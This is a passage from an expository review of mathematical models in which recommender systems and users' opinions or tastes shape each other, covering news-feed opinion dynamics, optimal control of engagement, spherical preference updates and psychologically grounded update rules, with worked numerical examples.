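The effect of matrix factorization varied by version. BiasedMF and SVD++ moved the men's share toward an even split, while WRMF stayed fairly close to the original proportions. A second test, with Crime and Sci-Fi films, gave much the same pattern. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work on the gender of book authors, in which matrix factorization strengthened biases more than nearest-neighbor methods did, so the domain or the data set probably matters too.

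The algorithms that dampened preferences were also the least accurate. On a ranking measure where higher is better, BiasedMF scored 0.200 and SVD++ 0.167 in the first test, compared with 0.572 for the user-based neighbor method and 0.480 for recommending the most popular films. The lists from BiasedMF and SVD++ may have been more balanced partly because these algorithms failed to learn what people liked.

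Lin and colleagues measured a single pass from histories to recommendations. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that such biases accumulate when a system trains on behavior that its recommendations produced. They suggest exploration and calibration (matching recommendations to the proportions of a user's interests) as remedies. If an algorithm raised the odds of an Action film by 20% in each pass and users watched what it recommended, someone who began with an even split would be watching 86% Action after ten passes, even if their taste had not changed.

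## Opinions that keep a tie to the user's starting view

Many opinion models, unlike those of Jiang and colleagues and of Kalimeris and colleagues, anchor each person to a starting view. They descend from a 1990 model by Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen, in which people average their starting view with the opinions around them. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019) applies this idea to one reader of a personalized news feed.

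### One reader and two kinds of article

The reader's opinion x on a single issue lies between −1 and 1. Every article takes one of two stances, r = −1 or r = +1. After each recommendation the opinion becomes

xₜ₊₁ = αx₀ + βxₜ + γrₜ

The anchor x₀ is the reader's initial opinion, and the weights α, β and γ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The reader clicks on an article with probability ½ + ½xr, so a reader with opinion 0.1 clicks on 55% of articles with stance +1 and 45% of those with stance −1.

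The model assumes that a headline changes the reader's opinion whether or not they click, so the reader's bias does not enter the update rule. If the feed picks stances at random, the opinion's long-run average is αx₀/(α + γ), which is on the reader's own side but closer to neutral than the anchor x₀. Any drift toward an extreme must therefore come from how the recommender uses the clicks. Rossi and colleagues consider the assumption about headlines conservative because they expect that a reader influenced only by clicked articles would drift further.

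The recommender first shows one article of each stance, in random order. From then on it compares the share of clicks each stance has received. It shows the stance with the higher share with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε, usually 0.05 in the simulations. If the shares are equal, it picks at random.

### Where the opinion settles

Take α = 0.2, β = 0.7 and γ = 0.1, an anchor of 0.1, and a recommender that always shows stance 1. The opinion moves from 0.1 to 0.02 + 0.07 + 0.1 = 0.19, then to 0.25 and 0.30. At the fixed point,

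x = 0.02 + 0.7x + 0.1, so 0.3x = 0.12 and x = 0.4

In general, the opinion settles a fraction γ/(α + γ) of the way from the anchor to the recommended stance. Here that is one third of the way from 0.1 to 1, or 0.4. Each round removes 30% of the remaining distance to 0.4, so the opinion is at 0.39 after ten rounds.

Without an anchor (α = 0, β = 0.9), the fixed point is 1 wherever the reader starts, and halving γ would only slow convergence. For the anchored reader, halving γ while keeping α at 0.2 lowers the fixed point from 0.4 to 0.28. Weak influence therefore has a weak effect on an anchored reader however long it lasts, but it can eventually move an unanchored reader's opinion to 1.

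With exploration, the long-run average opinion is

x∞ = (αx₀ ± γ(1 − 2ε)) / (α + γ)

The sign is plus if stance +1 stays ahead in clicks and minus if −1 does. At ε = 0.05, the reader in the example ends up at about 0.37 or −0.23. The formula assumes one stance stays ahead throughout. Rossi and colleagues support this with simulations whose results split into two groups close to the predicted values.

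A lead for +1 can last only if it produces a positive long-run opinion, since otherwise the reader would click more on −1, and likewise a lead for −1 can last only if it produces a negative one. Both outcomes are therefore possible if the anchor is between −(γ/α)(1 − 2ε) and +(γ/α)(1 − 2ε), or between −0.45 and +0.45 in the example. Simulations with 1,000 runs for each starting opinion match these limits well.

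For readers inside the limits, chance in the first clicks affects the outcome. After the two opening articles, −1 leads about 20% of the time for the reader with an anchor of 0.1, +1 leads about 30% of the time, and the two are tied otherwise. If ε = 0, the lead is permanent. A reader who clicks on the first −1 article and ignores the first +1 article never sees +1 again, because the click share of +1 stays at zero. This can happen even to a reader with an anchor of 0.9, well outside the limits. With exploration (ε > 0), the recommender still shows +1 sometimes, so it can discover the mistake.

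### Clicks gained by changing the reader

If +1 leads, the long-run click rate is ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)x∞. Without exploration, the reader whose opinion has moved from 0.1 to 0.4 clicks on 70% of articles. The reader would click on 55% if the opinion had stayed at 0.1, and on 50% with a random feed. Of the 20 percentage points gained over the random feed, 5 come from matching the reader's original opinion and 15 from changing it.

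Rossi and colleagues express this trade-off in one equation. Let Δ be the difference between the long-run opinion under the recommender and under a random feed, and let G be the gain in click rate. Then

G = (αx₀/2γ)Δ + ((α + γ)/2γ)Δ²

The exploration rate ε no longer appears in the equation. A platform can move along this curve by exploring more, but the curve itself depends only on the reader. In the example it is G = 0.1Δ + 1.5Δ². At ε = 0.05, Δ is 0.3 and the gain is 16.5 percentage points. Raising ε to 0.275 halves Δ and cuts the gain to 4.9 points, so the platform loses 70% of its extra clicks to remove half of its effect on the opinion. The exact figures assume that click probability rises linearly with agreement.

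An anchor also lowers a reader's click rate. Rossi and colleagues tried 116 combinations of the three weights with ε = 0.05. For readers who started neutral, the average click rate rose from 50% when articles had no influence to about 90% when the anchor had none.

They conclude that recommendations usually make opinions more extreme, meaning further from zero than the anchor. This measure doesn't show whether a reader has changed sides. With the same weights, a reader who starts at 0.3 can end up at −0.1, which counts as becoming milder.

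### Populations and viral videos

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, extend the model to 500 users of a short-video platform. The videos take k evenly spaced stances between −1 and 1. A user watches a fraction w of each video, and the opinion moves further the longer they watch:

w = 1/(1 + e^(−5xr))

xₜ₊₁ = λ(wr + (1 − w)xₜ) + (1 − λ)x₀

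In the main simulations λ = 0.9, so the anchor has a weight of 0.1. Users can also like or dislike a video, and a like is more probable when the video's stance is close to their own. The recommender scores each stance by combining the user's own likes and watch time with that stance's share of everyone's recent likes, then applies a softmax policy to the scores. Davidson and Ye ran each setting 50 times for 1,000 rounds.

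They measure polarization by dispersion and radicalization by the average squared opinion:

Dispersion = 2 × average of |x − mean opinion|

Radicalization = average of x²

If half the users are at 0.5 and half at −0.5, dispersion is 1 and radicalization is 0.25. Moving everyone to 0.5 lowers dispersion to 0 but leaves radicalization at 0.25. High dispersion does not prove users are in two camps, since opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 also give a dispersion of 1.

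One simulated population started with most users near neutral, and the other with opinions clustered at two opposed peaks. With 21 stances, the neutral population became more polarized and more radicalized, especially under steep policies. When steepness exceeded 16, dispersion rose by about 34% and radicalization by 69%. Both measures fell in the two-peaked population. Davidson and Ye conclude that neutral populations are more vulnerable, which is true of the change in radicalization but not of its level. Judging from the spread of the starting opinions, radicalization in the neutral population rose from about 0.14 to 0.24, still below the 0.27 at which the two-peaked population began.

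The watch-time formula contributes to the drift. A user at 0.3 watches 61% of a video with stance 0.3 but 82% of one with stance 1, so the recommender can gain watch time by serving more extreme videos even to mild users. Everyone watches exactly half of a neutral video, which Davidson and Ye list as a limitation.

The number of stances matters even more. Both populations became highly polarized when only the two extremes were available, as in the news-feed model. Adding neutral videos as a third option drew opinions toward the center instead, because these videos collected likes from all sides and went viral. The drift that Rossi and colleagues found may therefore depend partly on the absence of neutral articles. With 11 or more stances and a fairly mild policy, most users could watch videos close to their own view, and opinions changed little.

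Davidson and Ye also varied how much weight the recommender gave to everyone's likes, this time with 11 stances. When this weight was below one half, polarization and radicalization rose, mainly in the neutral population. Above one half, a single stance, usually neutral, dominated the feeds and both measures fell sharply. This drop depended on the stance of the viral content, since an extreme video that everyone watched could reduce dispersion while increasing radicalization. Because the model counts likes across the whole population, opposed groups cannot each have their own viral videos.

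The supplement repeats the simulations with an anchor weight of 0.8. The test of policy steepness gave different results, although Davidson and Ye describe the results as qualitatively similar. Both measures fell in both populations at every steepness, so the finding that a neutral population is vulnerable to steep policies depends on the weaker anchor in the main simulations.

### Choosing the policy by optimal control

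The models so far start with a policy and work out what it does to people. Optimal control starts with a cost and derives the policy that minimizes it. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, take this approach for a network of users with opinions on several topics. An opinion responds to the user's anchor, to the opinions of neighbors, to the user's views on related topics and to the recommended stance u. For one user and one topic, the equation is

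dx/dt = a(x₀ − x) + (u − x)

where a is the strength of the anchor. The platform adds up the following cost over all future time:

cost = −E·xu + P·x² + D·(x − x_eq)² + S·u²

The first term rewards engagement, modeled as agreement between the user's opinion and the recommendation. The other terms penalize extreme opinions, departures from the opinion x_eq that the user would hold without recommendations, and strong recommendations. In a network, another term penalizes differences between the recommendations that neighbors see.

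Completing the square shows when engagement outweighs the penalties. The quadratic part of the cost equals

S(u − Ex/2S)² + (P + D − E²/4S)x²

If P + D > E²/4S, both terms penalize large values, and a unique optimal policy keeps opinions stable. For example, if P + D = 1 and S = 1, the engagement weight E must be below 2. When weights differ between users or topics, Mariano and Frasca compare the smallest penalties with the largest engagement weight. This condition guarantees stability but can rule out weights that would also keep opinions stable.

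In *Structured Positive-Definite Optimal Control Synthesis of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, Mariano and Frasca (2026) show how to compute the policy when the condition holds. They first find the best steady state for everyone's opinions, then a feedback rule that corrects departures from it. This rule generally needs the opinions of the whole network to choose a recommendation for one person, so they also design rules that use only local information. The approximations they use to do this guarantee stability but may not give the optimal local rule.

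A stable policy can still move people's opinions a long way. With a = 1, an anchor of 0.5, P = 0.1, D = 0.9, S = 1 and E = 0, the best steady state is an opinion of 0.29, because the penalty on strong recommendations favors neutral ones. If E is 1.9 instead, which still satisfies the condition, the best steady state is 0.81, and the platform holds the user there by recommending a stance of about 1.13.

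### When the reward for engagement is too large

Beyond the limit, the optimal policy can make opinions grow forever. One of Mariano and Frasca's examples, reduced to a single topic, has a = 1, a neutral anchor, P + D = 9, S = 1 and E = 6. The cost is then

9x² − 6xu + u² = (u − 3x)²

The platform's cost, which is the penalties minus the engagement reward, is never negative. It stays at zero only if the platform recommends u = 3x, a stance three times as extreme as the user's present opinion, so this policy is optimal by the platform's own measure. Under this policy dx/dt = −x + (3x − x) = x, so any nonzero opinion grows exponentially.

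In other cases, no optimal policy exists. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) gives an example that for one topic reduces to a = 2, a neutral anchor and a cost of 3x² − 4xu + u². For a user who starts at 1, the total cost is −0.75 under the policy u = 2.5x, −0.95 under u = 2.9x and −0.995 under u = 2.99x, where a negative cost is a net benefit. These costs approach −1, but u = 3x holds the opinion at 1 forever and has a cost of 0. The benefit grows as the opinion fades more slowly but disappears if the opinion never fades, so the platform can always find a slightly better policy than the one it has.

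The same paper describes a ten-user network in which opinions on one topic settle while the average opinion on another grows without limit. It also adds a penalty C(u − x)² on recommendations far from the user's current opinion. For a single user, the penalty helps only modestly. With P + D = 1 and S = 4, even a very large C raises the limit on E from 4 to just under 5, and with P + D = S = 1 it doesn't raise the limit at all.

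Users in these examples have anchors, but their opinions can still grow without limit because the recommended stance u can. In the news-feed model, every article's position lies between −1 and 1. If u had the same bounds in the example where opinions grow exponentially, the opinion could settle only between −0.5 and 0.5. An anchor therefore bounds the drift only if the available content is also bounded. Mariano and Frasca leave such limits on content to future work, and they assume the platform knows every user's opinion and the structure of the network.

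## Tastes that move toward liked items and away from disliked ones

The news-feed reader in the previous section moves toward whatever the feed shows, even if they disagree with it. Under biased assimilation, a person moves toward content they like and away from content they dislike. Hązła, Jin and colleagues (2019) proposed an update rule of this kind in *A Geometric Model of Opinion Polarization*, for advertisers and political campaigns that send everyone the same messages. In *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, Dean and Morgenstern apply it to a recommender that chooses items for each person separately.

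### The update rule

The preference vector p and the item vector q both have length 1. Each time the user consumes an item, the model adds a multiple of the item vector and then rescales the result to length 1:

p̃ = p + η(p·q)q

new p = p̃ / ‖p̃‖

The step size η, a positive number, measures how impressionable the user is. If η = 0.1 and the earlier film-goer, at (0.8, −0.6), is recommended a pure comedy, with item vector (1, 0), the affinity is 0.8. Then p̃ is (0.88, −0.6), which has length 1.065, and rescaling puts the user at (0.83, −0.56). A purely violent film, (0, 1), has an affinity of −0.6 and would instead move the user to (0.77, −0.64), strengthening the dislike of violence.

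Because the preference vector's length is fixed, the stronger taste for comedy came with a weaker aversion to violence. Hązła and colleagues defend this constraint by assuming that each person has a fixed "budget of importance" to divide among topics. Only the vector's direction matters, because doubling p would double p̃, and rescaling would then remove the factor of two. The model therefore cannot represent someone who loses interest in everything at once.

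An item and its exact opposite have the same effect, because replacing q with −q also reverses the sign of the affinity, and the two changes cancel. Showing users an item they dislike therefore never makes them like it. A persuader has to start with a related item that the user does like. Hązła and colleagues think most persuasion works this way, by arguing that x is good because it resembles y, which both people like. Suppose a target item lies at 100° to the user's taste, so the user mildly dislikes it. At η = 0.1, showing an item halfway between them four times moves the user about 11° toward the target. The target is then at 89°, the affinity is slightly positive, and showing the target itself moves the user closer to it.

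### What happens when one item repeats

Let a be the affinity p·q. We can split the preference vector into a part along q, of size a, and a part at right angles to q, of size √(1 − a²). The update multiplies the part along q by 1 + η and leaves the other part alone, and rescaling multiplies both by the same positive number. The sign of the affinity therefore never changes. The ratio of the two parts shrinks by a factor of 1 + η with every showing. The square of this ratio is (1 − a²)/a², or 1/a² − 1, so after t showings

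1/aₜ² − 1 = (1 + η)^(−2t) × (1/a₀² − 1)

Dean and Morgenstern's proposition has the exponent −t, but the recursion in their proof gives −2t, and the difference doubles the speed of convergence.

With η = 0.1 and a starting affinity of 0.2, the right-hand side starts at 24. The affinity reaches 0.47 after 10 showings, 0.81 after 20 and more than 0.999 after 50. If it starts at −0.2, it falls to −0.999 after 50 showings. An affinity of exactly zero does not change, but this fixed point is unstable because any liking or disliking, however small, grows.

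Dean and Morgenstern also consider a user who becomes less impressionable over time, with step size η/(t + s), where s is a positive offset. A larger s makes the early steps smaller. If η and s are both 1, the factor (1 + η)^(−2t) becomes 1/(t + 1)². The same user then needs 109 showings to pass 0.999, although the first few have a much larger effect.

### Why high ratings are easy to get

Recommendation algorithms often aim for low regret, which is the total shortfall from the best possible score. The best possible affinity is 1, so the regret after T rounds is the sum of 1 − aₜ. Since 1 − a is never more than 1/a² − 1, adding up the closed form gives a limit that holds for any number of rounds:

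regret ≤ (1 + η)²/(η² + 2η) × (1/a₀² − 1)

(The published proposition has η² + 1 in the numerator, but the proof gives (1 + η)².) In the example, the limit is 138, but the actual regret is only about 12, no matter how long the showings continue. Over 1,000 rounds, the average affinity is 0.988. An item that began with an affinity of 0.9 would have averaged 0.999, so a platform gains almost nothing over the long run from finding the better match.

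The recommender can therefore show any item on the user's side of the sphere, meaning any item with positive affinity. If that side is unknown, the recommender can use two items, one that the user likes and one that the user dislikes. It picks one at random, shows it for a while, adds up the noisy ratings, and switches to the other if the total is negative. Dean and Morgenstern prove that the expected regret grows only with the logarithm of T, provided the two items also have a negative inner product. Under this condition, a user who is shown the disliked item first still has a positive affinity for the other one when the recommender switches.

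A high score is therefore a poor measure of how well the system served the person's earlier tastes. The user who started at 0.2 now gives the item nearly the maximum rating, but the item's affinity with their original preference vector is still 0.2.

### Keeping a taste where it was

Dean and Morgenstern propose a different goal of keeping preferences roughly where they began. The score in each round becomes pₜ·p₀, the inner product of the current and initial preference vectors, and regret is again the shortfall from 1. Always showing an item identical to p₀ would give a perfect score, but the catalogue may not have one. Repeating the closest item fails because the user's preferences converge to it, and regret then grows by a nearly constant amount every round.

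Showing a random mix of items can do better than showing a single item. Suppose a user likes comedy and drama equally, so that p₀ = (0.71, 0.71), and the catalogue has a comedy with some drama in it, (0.97, 0.26), and a drama with some comedy, (0.26, 0.97). Each is 30° from the user's taste. If the system shows only the comedy, the user's taste moves to match it, and the score falls to 0.87. If the system instead picks one of the two films with equal probability each round, they pull the user's taste in opposite directions.

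To see what the mix does on average, write αᵢ for the probability of showing item i. The average of (p·q)q is then Σp, with

Σ = sum over items of αᵢ qᵢqᵢᵀ

In the example, Σ multiplies the part of p along the original taste by 0.75 and the part at right angles to it by 0.25. Each round enlarges the first part more than the second, so after rescaling, any departure from the original taste tends to shrink. The eigenvectors of a matrix such as Σ are the directions it scales without rotating, and its eigenvalues are the scaling factors. The user's taste tends toward the dominant eigenvector, the one with the largest eigenvalue.

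It isn't enough for the items to average out to the user's taste. If we replace the two films with a farce at (0.97, −0.26) and a tragedy at (−0.26, 0.97), they add up to exactly (0.71, 0.71), but each is now 60° from it, and the eigenvalues swap. The user drifts toward loving one genre and hating the other, because whichever film comes up more often early on makes the user like the other one less.

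The catalogue is rich enough for a given taste v if it meets two conditions. It must be possible to write v as a sum of item vectors with nonnegative weights wᵢ, after reversing the sign of any item the user dislikes. The mix must also stretch v more than any other direction. For the latter, up to ties, it suffices that every item in the mix satisfies

wᵢ × (sum over items j in the mix of |qᵢ·qⱼ|) ≤ |qᵢ·v|

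For two items at equal angles on either side of v, this holds for angles up to 45°. The probability of showing an item is proportional to wᵢ/|qᵢ·v|. For the same weight, an item the user likes less must appear more often, because each showing moves the user's tastes less. A standard optimization program can check whether suitable weights exist and pick the ones with the largest gap between the top two eigenvalues.

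Keeping the user's taste in place lowers ratings. The user in the comedy and drama example rates each film about 0.87 when the platform mixes the two, but would soon rate a single repeated film nearly 1, so a recommender that maximizes affinity would never choose the mix.

### What the logarithmic guarantee is worth

Dean and Morgenstern prove that the regret of such a mix grows only logarithmically when its dominant eigenvector is p₀. They take the convergence result from Huang, Niles-Weed and Ward (2021), in *Streaming k-PCA*, who studied Oja's algorithm, a way of finding the dominant direction in a stream of data. Its update has the same form as the update of the user's taste. With step size η/(t + s), the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ,

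1 − (pₜ·v)² ≤ 4e²(s + 2)/(s + 1 + t)

The right-hand side falls like 1/t, so its sum over T rounds grows like log T. The regret bound also requires that no two items in the mix have a negative inner product, and that none has a negative affinity with v or p₀. These conditions prevent the user from flipping to the opposite taste. If the catalogue only allows a target v near p₀, the bound gains a linear term, T‖v − p₀‖.

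The theorem's constants are very large. It requires η to be at least 8 divided by the eigenvalue gap. In the two-film example the gap is 0.5, so η must be at least 16. For 95% confidence, the offset s must then be around 300 million, if we use the theorem's upper limit of 175 for one of its constants. With these values, the right-hand side stays above 1 for the first eight billion recommendations, so the bound is uninformative until then. The logarithm describes how regret eventually grows, but it can't be used to estimate how far a real user would drift.

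In data analysis, an engineer can choose the step size, but *Streaming PCA* (2026) points out that the 1/t rate requires a step constant of at least the order of one over the eigenvalue gap, and people rarely know the gap in advance. In the preference model, the step size represents how impressionable the user is. A platform can widen the gap by changing the mix of items it recommends, but it cannot change the user's impressionability to meet the step-size requirement.

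If a user's step size never shrinks, their taste does not converge, because every film moves it a little, but the movement can be small. For the two-film mix at η = 0.1, by an approximate calculation, the user's taste is typically about 7° from the original and the average score is 0.99. Regret then grows in proportion to time, at slightly under 1 per 100 rounds, compared with about 13 per 100 rounds if the system repeated one of the films.

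### Learning a taste that every rating changes

The mix depends on p₀, which the recommender has to infer from ratings, and each recommendation changes the taste it is trying to measure. Without noise, this turns out to be harmless. The length of p̃ depends only on the affinity:

‖p̃‖² = 1 + (2η + η²)(p·q)²

If a rating equals the affinity, the system can therefore use it to calculate how much rescaling the item caused. In the opening example, the film-goer rates the comedy 0.8, so the rescaling factor is 1.065. If the violent film comes next, the film-goer rates it −0.563. Multiplying by 1.065 recovers the original −0.6. A system that ignored the rescaling would underestimate how much the film-goer originally disliked violence.

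Dean and Morgenstern prove that if the items shown span all the features, the ratings distinguish p₀ from every other starting point close to it. If the step sizes are also known and the ratings are exact, the rescaling formula implies that the ratings determine p₀ completely. Each rating, multiplied by the rescaling factors accumulated so far, gives a linear equation in p₀, and items that span the features give enough of these equations to solve for p₀.

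Real ratings are noisy, and an error in one rating also distorts the correction applied to all later ones. Dean and Morgenstern left noisy ratings to future work. *Learning and Control Beyond Linearity* (Sattar, Jedra and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial that Dean co-wrote, uses changing preferences as an example of a bilinear observation, in which the measurement is a product of the hidden state and the chosen input. It gives guarantees for learning several kinds of system from one noisy sequence of data. None of these systems includes the rescaling step, so the results do not transfer directly to tastes on a sphere.

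A recommender also may not be able to treat learning and steering as separate tasks. In standard linear control with quadratic costs, it is optimal to estimate the state as well as possible and then act as if the estimate were correct. *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations* (Sattar, Choi and colleagues, 2025) proves that this fails when the observations are bilinear, and that in some settings the standard controller is locally the worst choice. The paper assumes that the state changes linearly, but a similar difficulty is likely here because the item shown determines both what the recommender learns and how the user's tastes move.

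### The starting taste as a standard

The stationarity score falls whenever a user's preferences change. It falls as much when someone gradually comes to love opera as when the system leads someone the same distance toward gambling videos. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) instead treat changes as safe if users would undergo them without interference from the system. In their simulations, recommenders that kept preference changes close to these safe ones avoided manipulative behavior and still produced engagement.

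In the spherical model the two baselines are the same, because a user who sees nothing never changes. Dean and Morgenstern suggest adding internal causes of change and separating what people do from what they prefer, but their guarantee covers neither. A perfect baseline seems unlikely. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight definitions of good behavior toward people whose preferences can change, and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or is too risk-averse. Holding a taste at its starting point seems too risk-averse.

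The guarantee also assumes a passive user. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh cite surveys in which people choose strategically what to consume, and psychological work on "hedonic adaptation", which holds that opinions return to a baseline after a temporary change. If that is right, people can undo some of the drift by watching less, whereas in the sphere model a user who stops watching keeps the changed taste forever.

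## Which update rules have support in psychology

In the spherical model, users never tire of a film they like or come to like one they dislike, though psychologists have observed both changes in the laboratory. *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (Curmei, Haupt and colleagues, 2022) turns three psychological effects into update rules and simulates a recommender with each. The rules differ in how a user reacts to seeing the same thing again, which determines whether the feedback loop reinforces or corrects itself.

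### Mere exposure

Mere exposure is the tendency to like things more after encountering them repeatedly. Curmei and colleagues describe an experiment in which people saw pictures of invented products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each extra showing of a proportion raised its attractiveness rating by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to the product's unfamiliarity. *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect* compared advertising images that people had already seen with new ones. The familiar images scored higher by 0.48 standard deviations of the difference. If the differences follow a bell curve, about two in three people preferred them.

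With p and q again as the preference and item vectors, the update rule is

new p = p + γ(q − p)

As in the opinion example, the user moves part of the way toward the item, whatever they thought of it. If the item vector has length 1 and the system keeps repeating the item, then

new rating = (1 − γ) × rating + γ

At γ = 0.1, a rating of −0.2 rises to 0.58 after 10 showings and 0.99 after 50. In the spherical model, an item that starts at −0.2 falls to −0.999 after 50 showings.

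The formula doesn't always match the effect it represents. It moves the rating toward 1 from above as well as below, so a fan whose rating starts at 2 likes the item less with every showing.

The laboratory results give a rough estimate of γ. For someone at the middle of the seven-point scale, a gain of 0.2 is about 7% of the distance to the top, so γ is about 0.07. At that rate, it takes about 10 showings to cover half the distance. With the smaller gain of 0.03, it takes about 69.

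The effect also depends on conditions that the formula omits. *When twice is better than once* found that repetition increased liking only when other items came in between. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported a study that found no effect for faces. According to *Headlines win elections*, a study of fictitious news media and voting, about ten showings reliably produce the effect, but for some stimuli it reverses, especially after 30 or more.

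### Operant conditioning

Operant conditioning is learning from reward and punishment. Hungry rats in B. F. Skinner's experiments pressed a button more and more often when it released food. For people, Curmei and colleagues cite a simulated shopping experiment in which features such as shipping cost, delivery time and price rewarded the choice of one of two online shops. Curmei and colleagues report that a significant fraction of participants followed the rewards, but give no effect size. They also acknowledge that the theory concerns behavior, so applying it to preferences requires a further assumption.

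In their rule, users react to surprise s, the difference between a rating and the user's usual rating:

s = arctan(rating − usual rating)

new p = p + γ|s|(q − p) after a good surprise

new p = p + γ|s|(−q − p) after a disappointment

The usual rating is an average of past ratings that gives recent ones more weight. The paper prints the subtraction in reverse, as the usual rating minus the new one, and so does Curmei's doctoral thesis, *Feedback Driven Dynamics in Socio-Algorithmic Systems* (2024). As printed, the formula would increase users' preference for items that disappoint them, which contradicts the accompanying text.

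Disappointments change a rating more than good surprises do. For an item of length 1 that the user rates r, a good surprise raises the rating by γ|s|(1 − r), while an equally large disappointment lowers it by γ|s|(1 + r). At r = 0.8, the disappointment moves the rating nine times as far.

When the system repeats an item, the user's rating of it rises until the usual rating catches up and the surprise disappears. One slightly bad experience can then start a decline. The usual rating falls more slowly than the current one, so the user is disappointed again each time. In the simulations, the user lost interest almost completely, until an item came as a pleasant surprise and the cycle began again. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such cycles, and suggest that the formula may exaggerate the effect of disappointment.

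### Hedonic adaptation and boredom

For hedonic adaptation, the return to a baseline, Curmei and colleagues summarize four experiments with everyday items, all of which used a 100-point scale:

| What people experienced | Fall in happiness with it |
|---|---|
| A sticker on an everyday object, over three days | 4.5 points |
| An image from a web search, shown six times for 10 seconds | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
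| A painting, shown three times for 15 seconds | about 12 points |
| A song, between 10 seconds and one minute in | 15 points |

Their rule moves the user toward a fixed baseline vector b:

new p = p + γ(b − p)

This formula does not include the item, so a user who starts at the baseline stays there no matter how often a song plays. The people in the song experiment, however, lost interest within a minute. The formula can reproduce their decline only if the song had first raised their liking above the baseline.

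These experiments measured something closer to satiation, a loss of appetite for the particular thing that someone keeps consuming. *Changing the Tune* found that as listeners heard more pieces expressing the same emotion, they liked music with that emotion less. The number of presentations accounted for 13% of the variance in liking that other factors left unexplained. Their liking for music with a contrasting emotion did not decline in this way. A satiation rule therefore has to track what the user has recently consumed.

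### One film under two rules

Suppose that a user initially rates a film 0.5, the baseline rating is 0.2, and the system shows the film repeatedly. With γ = 0.1 for each effect, the ratings are:

| Showings | Mere exposure | Hedonic adaptation | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| 20 | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

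The combined rule has the same form as the rule for the anchored news-feed reader. Mere exposure corresponds to the influence of the articles and hedonic adaptation to the anchor, although here the baseline can differ from the starting view.

Now suppose the recommender chooses between this film and an unrelated one whose current and baseline ratings are both 0.45, and always shows whichever one the user currently rates higher. Under mere exposure, every showing increases the first film's lead, so the second is never shown. Under hedonic adaptation, the first film's rating falls to 0.44 after two showings, and the recommender switches to the second.

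Satiation produces a third pattern. If each showing lowers a film's appeal by 0.1 and half of any earlier loss disappears every round, the same policy alternates between the two films forever.

Exposure and boredom together can explain why liking sometimes rises and then falls. If each showing in the table also lowers the film's appeal by 0.01, and the user gets no break to recover, the mere-exposure rating peaks at about 0.75 after 16 showings and is back near 0.5 by the 50th. The loop is then self-reinforcing at first and self-correcting later, a pattern that neither rule can reproduce alone.

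### How the rule changes a recommender's performance

Curmei and colleagues simulated the three rules with catalogues of up to 5,000 random items. Under mere exposure, a recommender that always showed the user's favorite item led the user to settle on a single item. Uniformly random recommendations kept the user's taste near zero.

With a softmax policy, the length of the preference vector stayed fairly constant while its direction wandered. The reason is that their item vectors come from a normal distribution. If each feature has variance 1, items at v have density proportional to e^(−‖v‖²/2). The policy multiplies this by e^(βv·û), where û is the direction of the estimated taste and has length 1. Completing the square gives

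e^(−‖v‖²/2) × e^(βv·û) = e^(β²/2) × e^(−‖v − βû‖²/2)

The recommended items therefore form another bell curve, centered on βû, and mere exposure pulls the user toward that center. If the catalogue has items that far from the origin, the length of the user's preference vector settles near the steepness β. Nothing keeps the vector's direction fixed, so chance recommendations can change it.

Under operant conditioning, steeper policies made the swings in taste larger and more frequent. Hedonic adaptation reduced the other two effects but did not eliminate them. The patterns changed little when the recommender had perfect knowledge of the user, so its estimation errors were not their main cause.

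The update rule also determines which policy performs best. For a user with fixed tastes, softmax achieves the greatest possible diversity at any required average rating. Diversity here means entropy, which is highest when recommendations are spread evenly over the catalogue. Under mere exposure, Curmei and colleagues found a policy that beats softmax on both diversity and ratings. It uses softmax but recommends only items in the direction the user's estimated taste has just moved. This keeps the user's taste circling through the catalogue, so they give high ratings to constantly changing content. A platform that measured only engagement and diversity would prefer this policy, even though it works by changing what people like.

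### How to judge a preference model

Curmei and colleagues recommend that modelers start from a documented psychological effect, express it as a formula, derive testable predictions and compare them with data from a real platform. They did not make that comparison themselves.

They also want a formula to behave plausibly under different recommenders and starting points. They consider it implausible, for example, that a user would consume a single type of content almost all the time. Their own mere-exposure rule produces this result when the recommender always shows the user's favorite type, so by this standard the rule needs to include some form of boredom.

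They criticize Jiang and colleagues for predicting unbounded interest, but this objection is weak because in that model it means only that the click probability approaches 0 or 1. They also compare the model to mere exposure, although an item with a positive δ becomes less interesting when the user sees it and doesn't click. They have a stronger objection to Kalimeris and colleagues, whose model lets the system's estimate directly affect the user's true preference.

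A good fit to platform data would not be enough to confirm a rule. For example, a moving average of the genres someone has played follows the mere-exposure formula even if the person's taste never changes. Curmei and colleagues note that a 2021 model of music listening by Sanna Passino and colleagues uses this formula without reference to psychology.

### Evidence for biased assimilation

The spherical update rule assumes biased assimilation. The best-known evidence for this assumption comes from a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half opposed it. Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting it doesn't. Both groups found the study that supported their own view more convincing, and both reported that their views had become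 stronger.

The students reported how much their own views had changed. Arthur Miller and colleagues repeated the experiment in 1993 and again found biased judgments of the evidence, but little polarization when they compared attitudes measured before and after.

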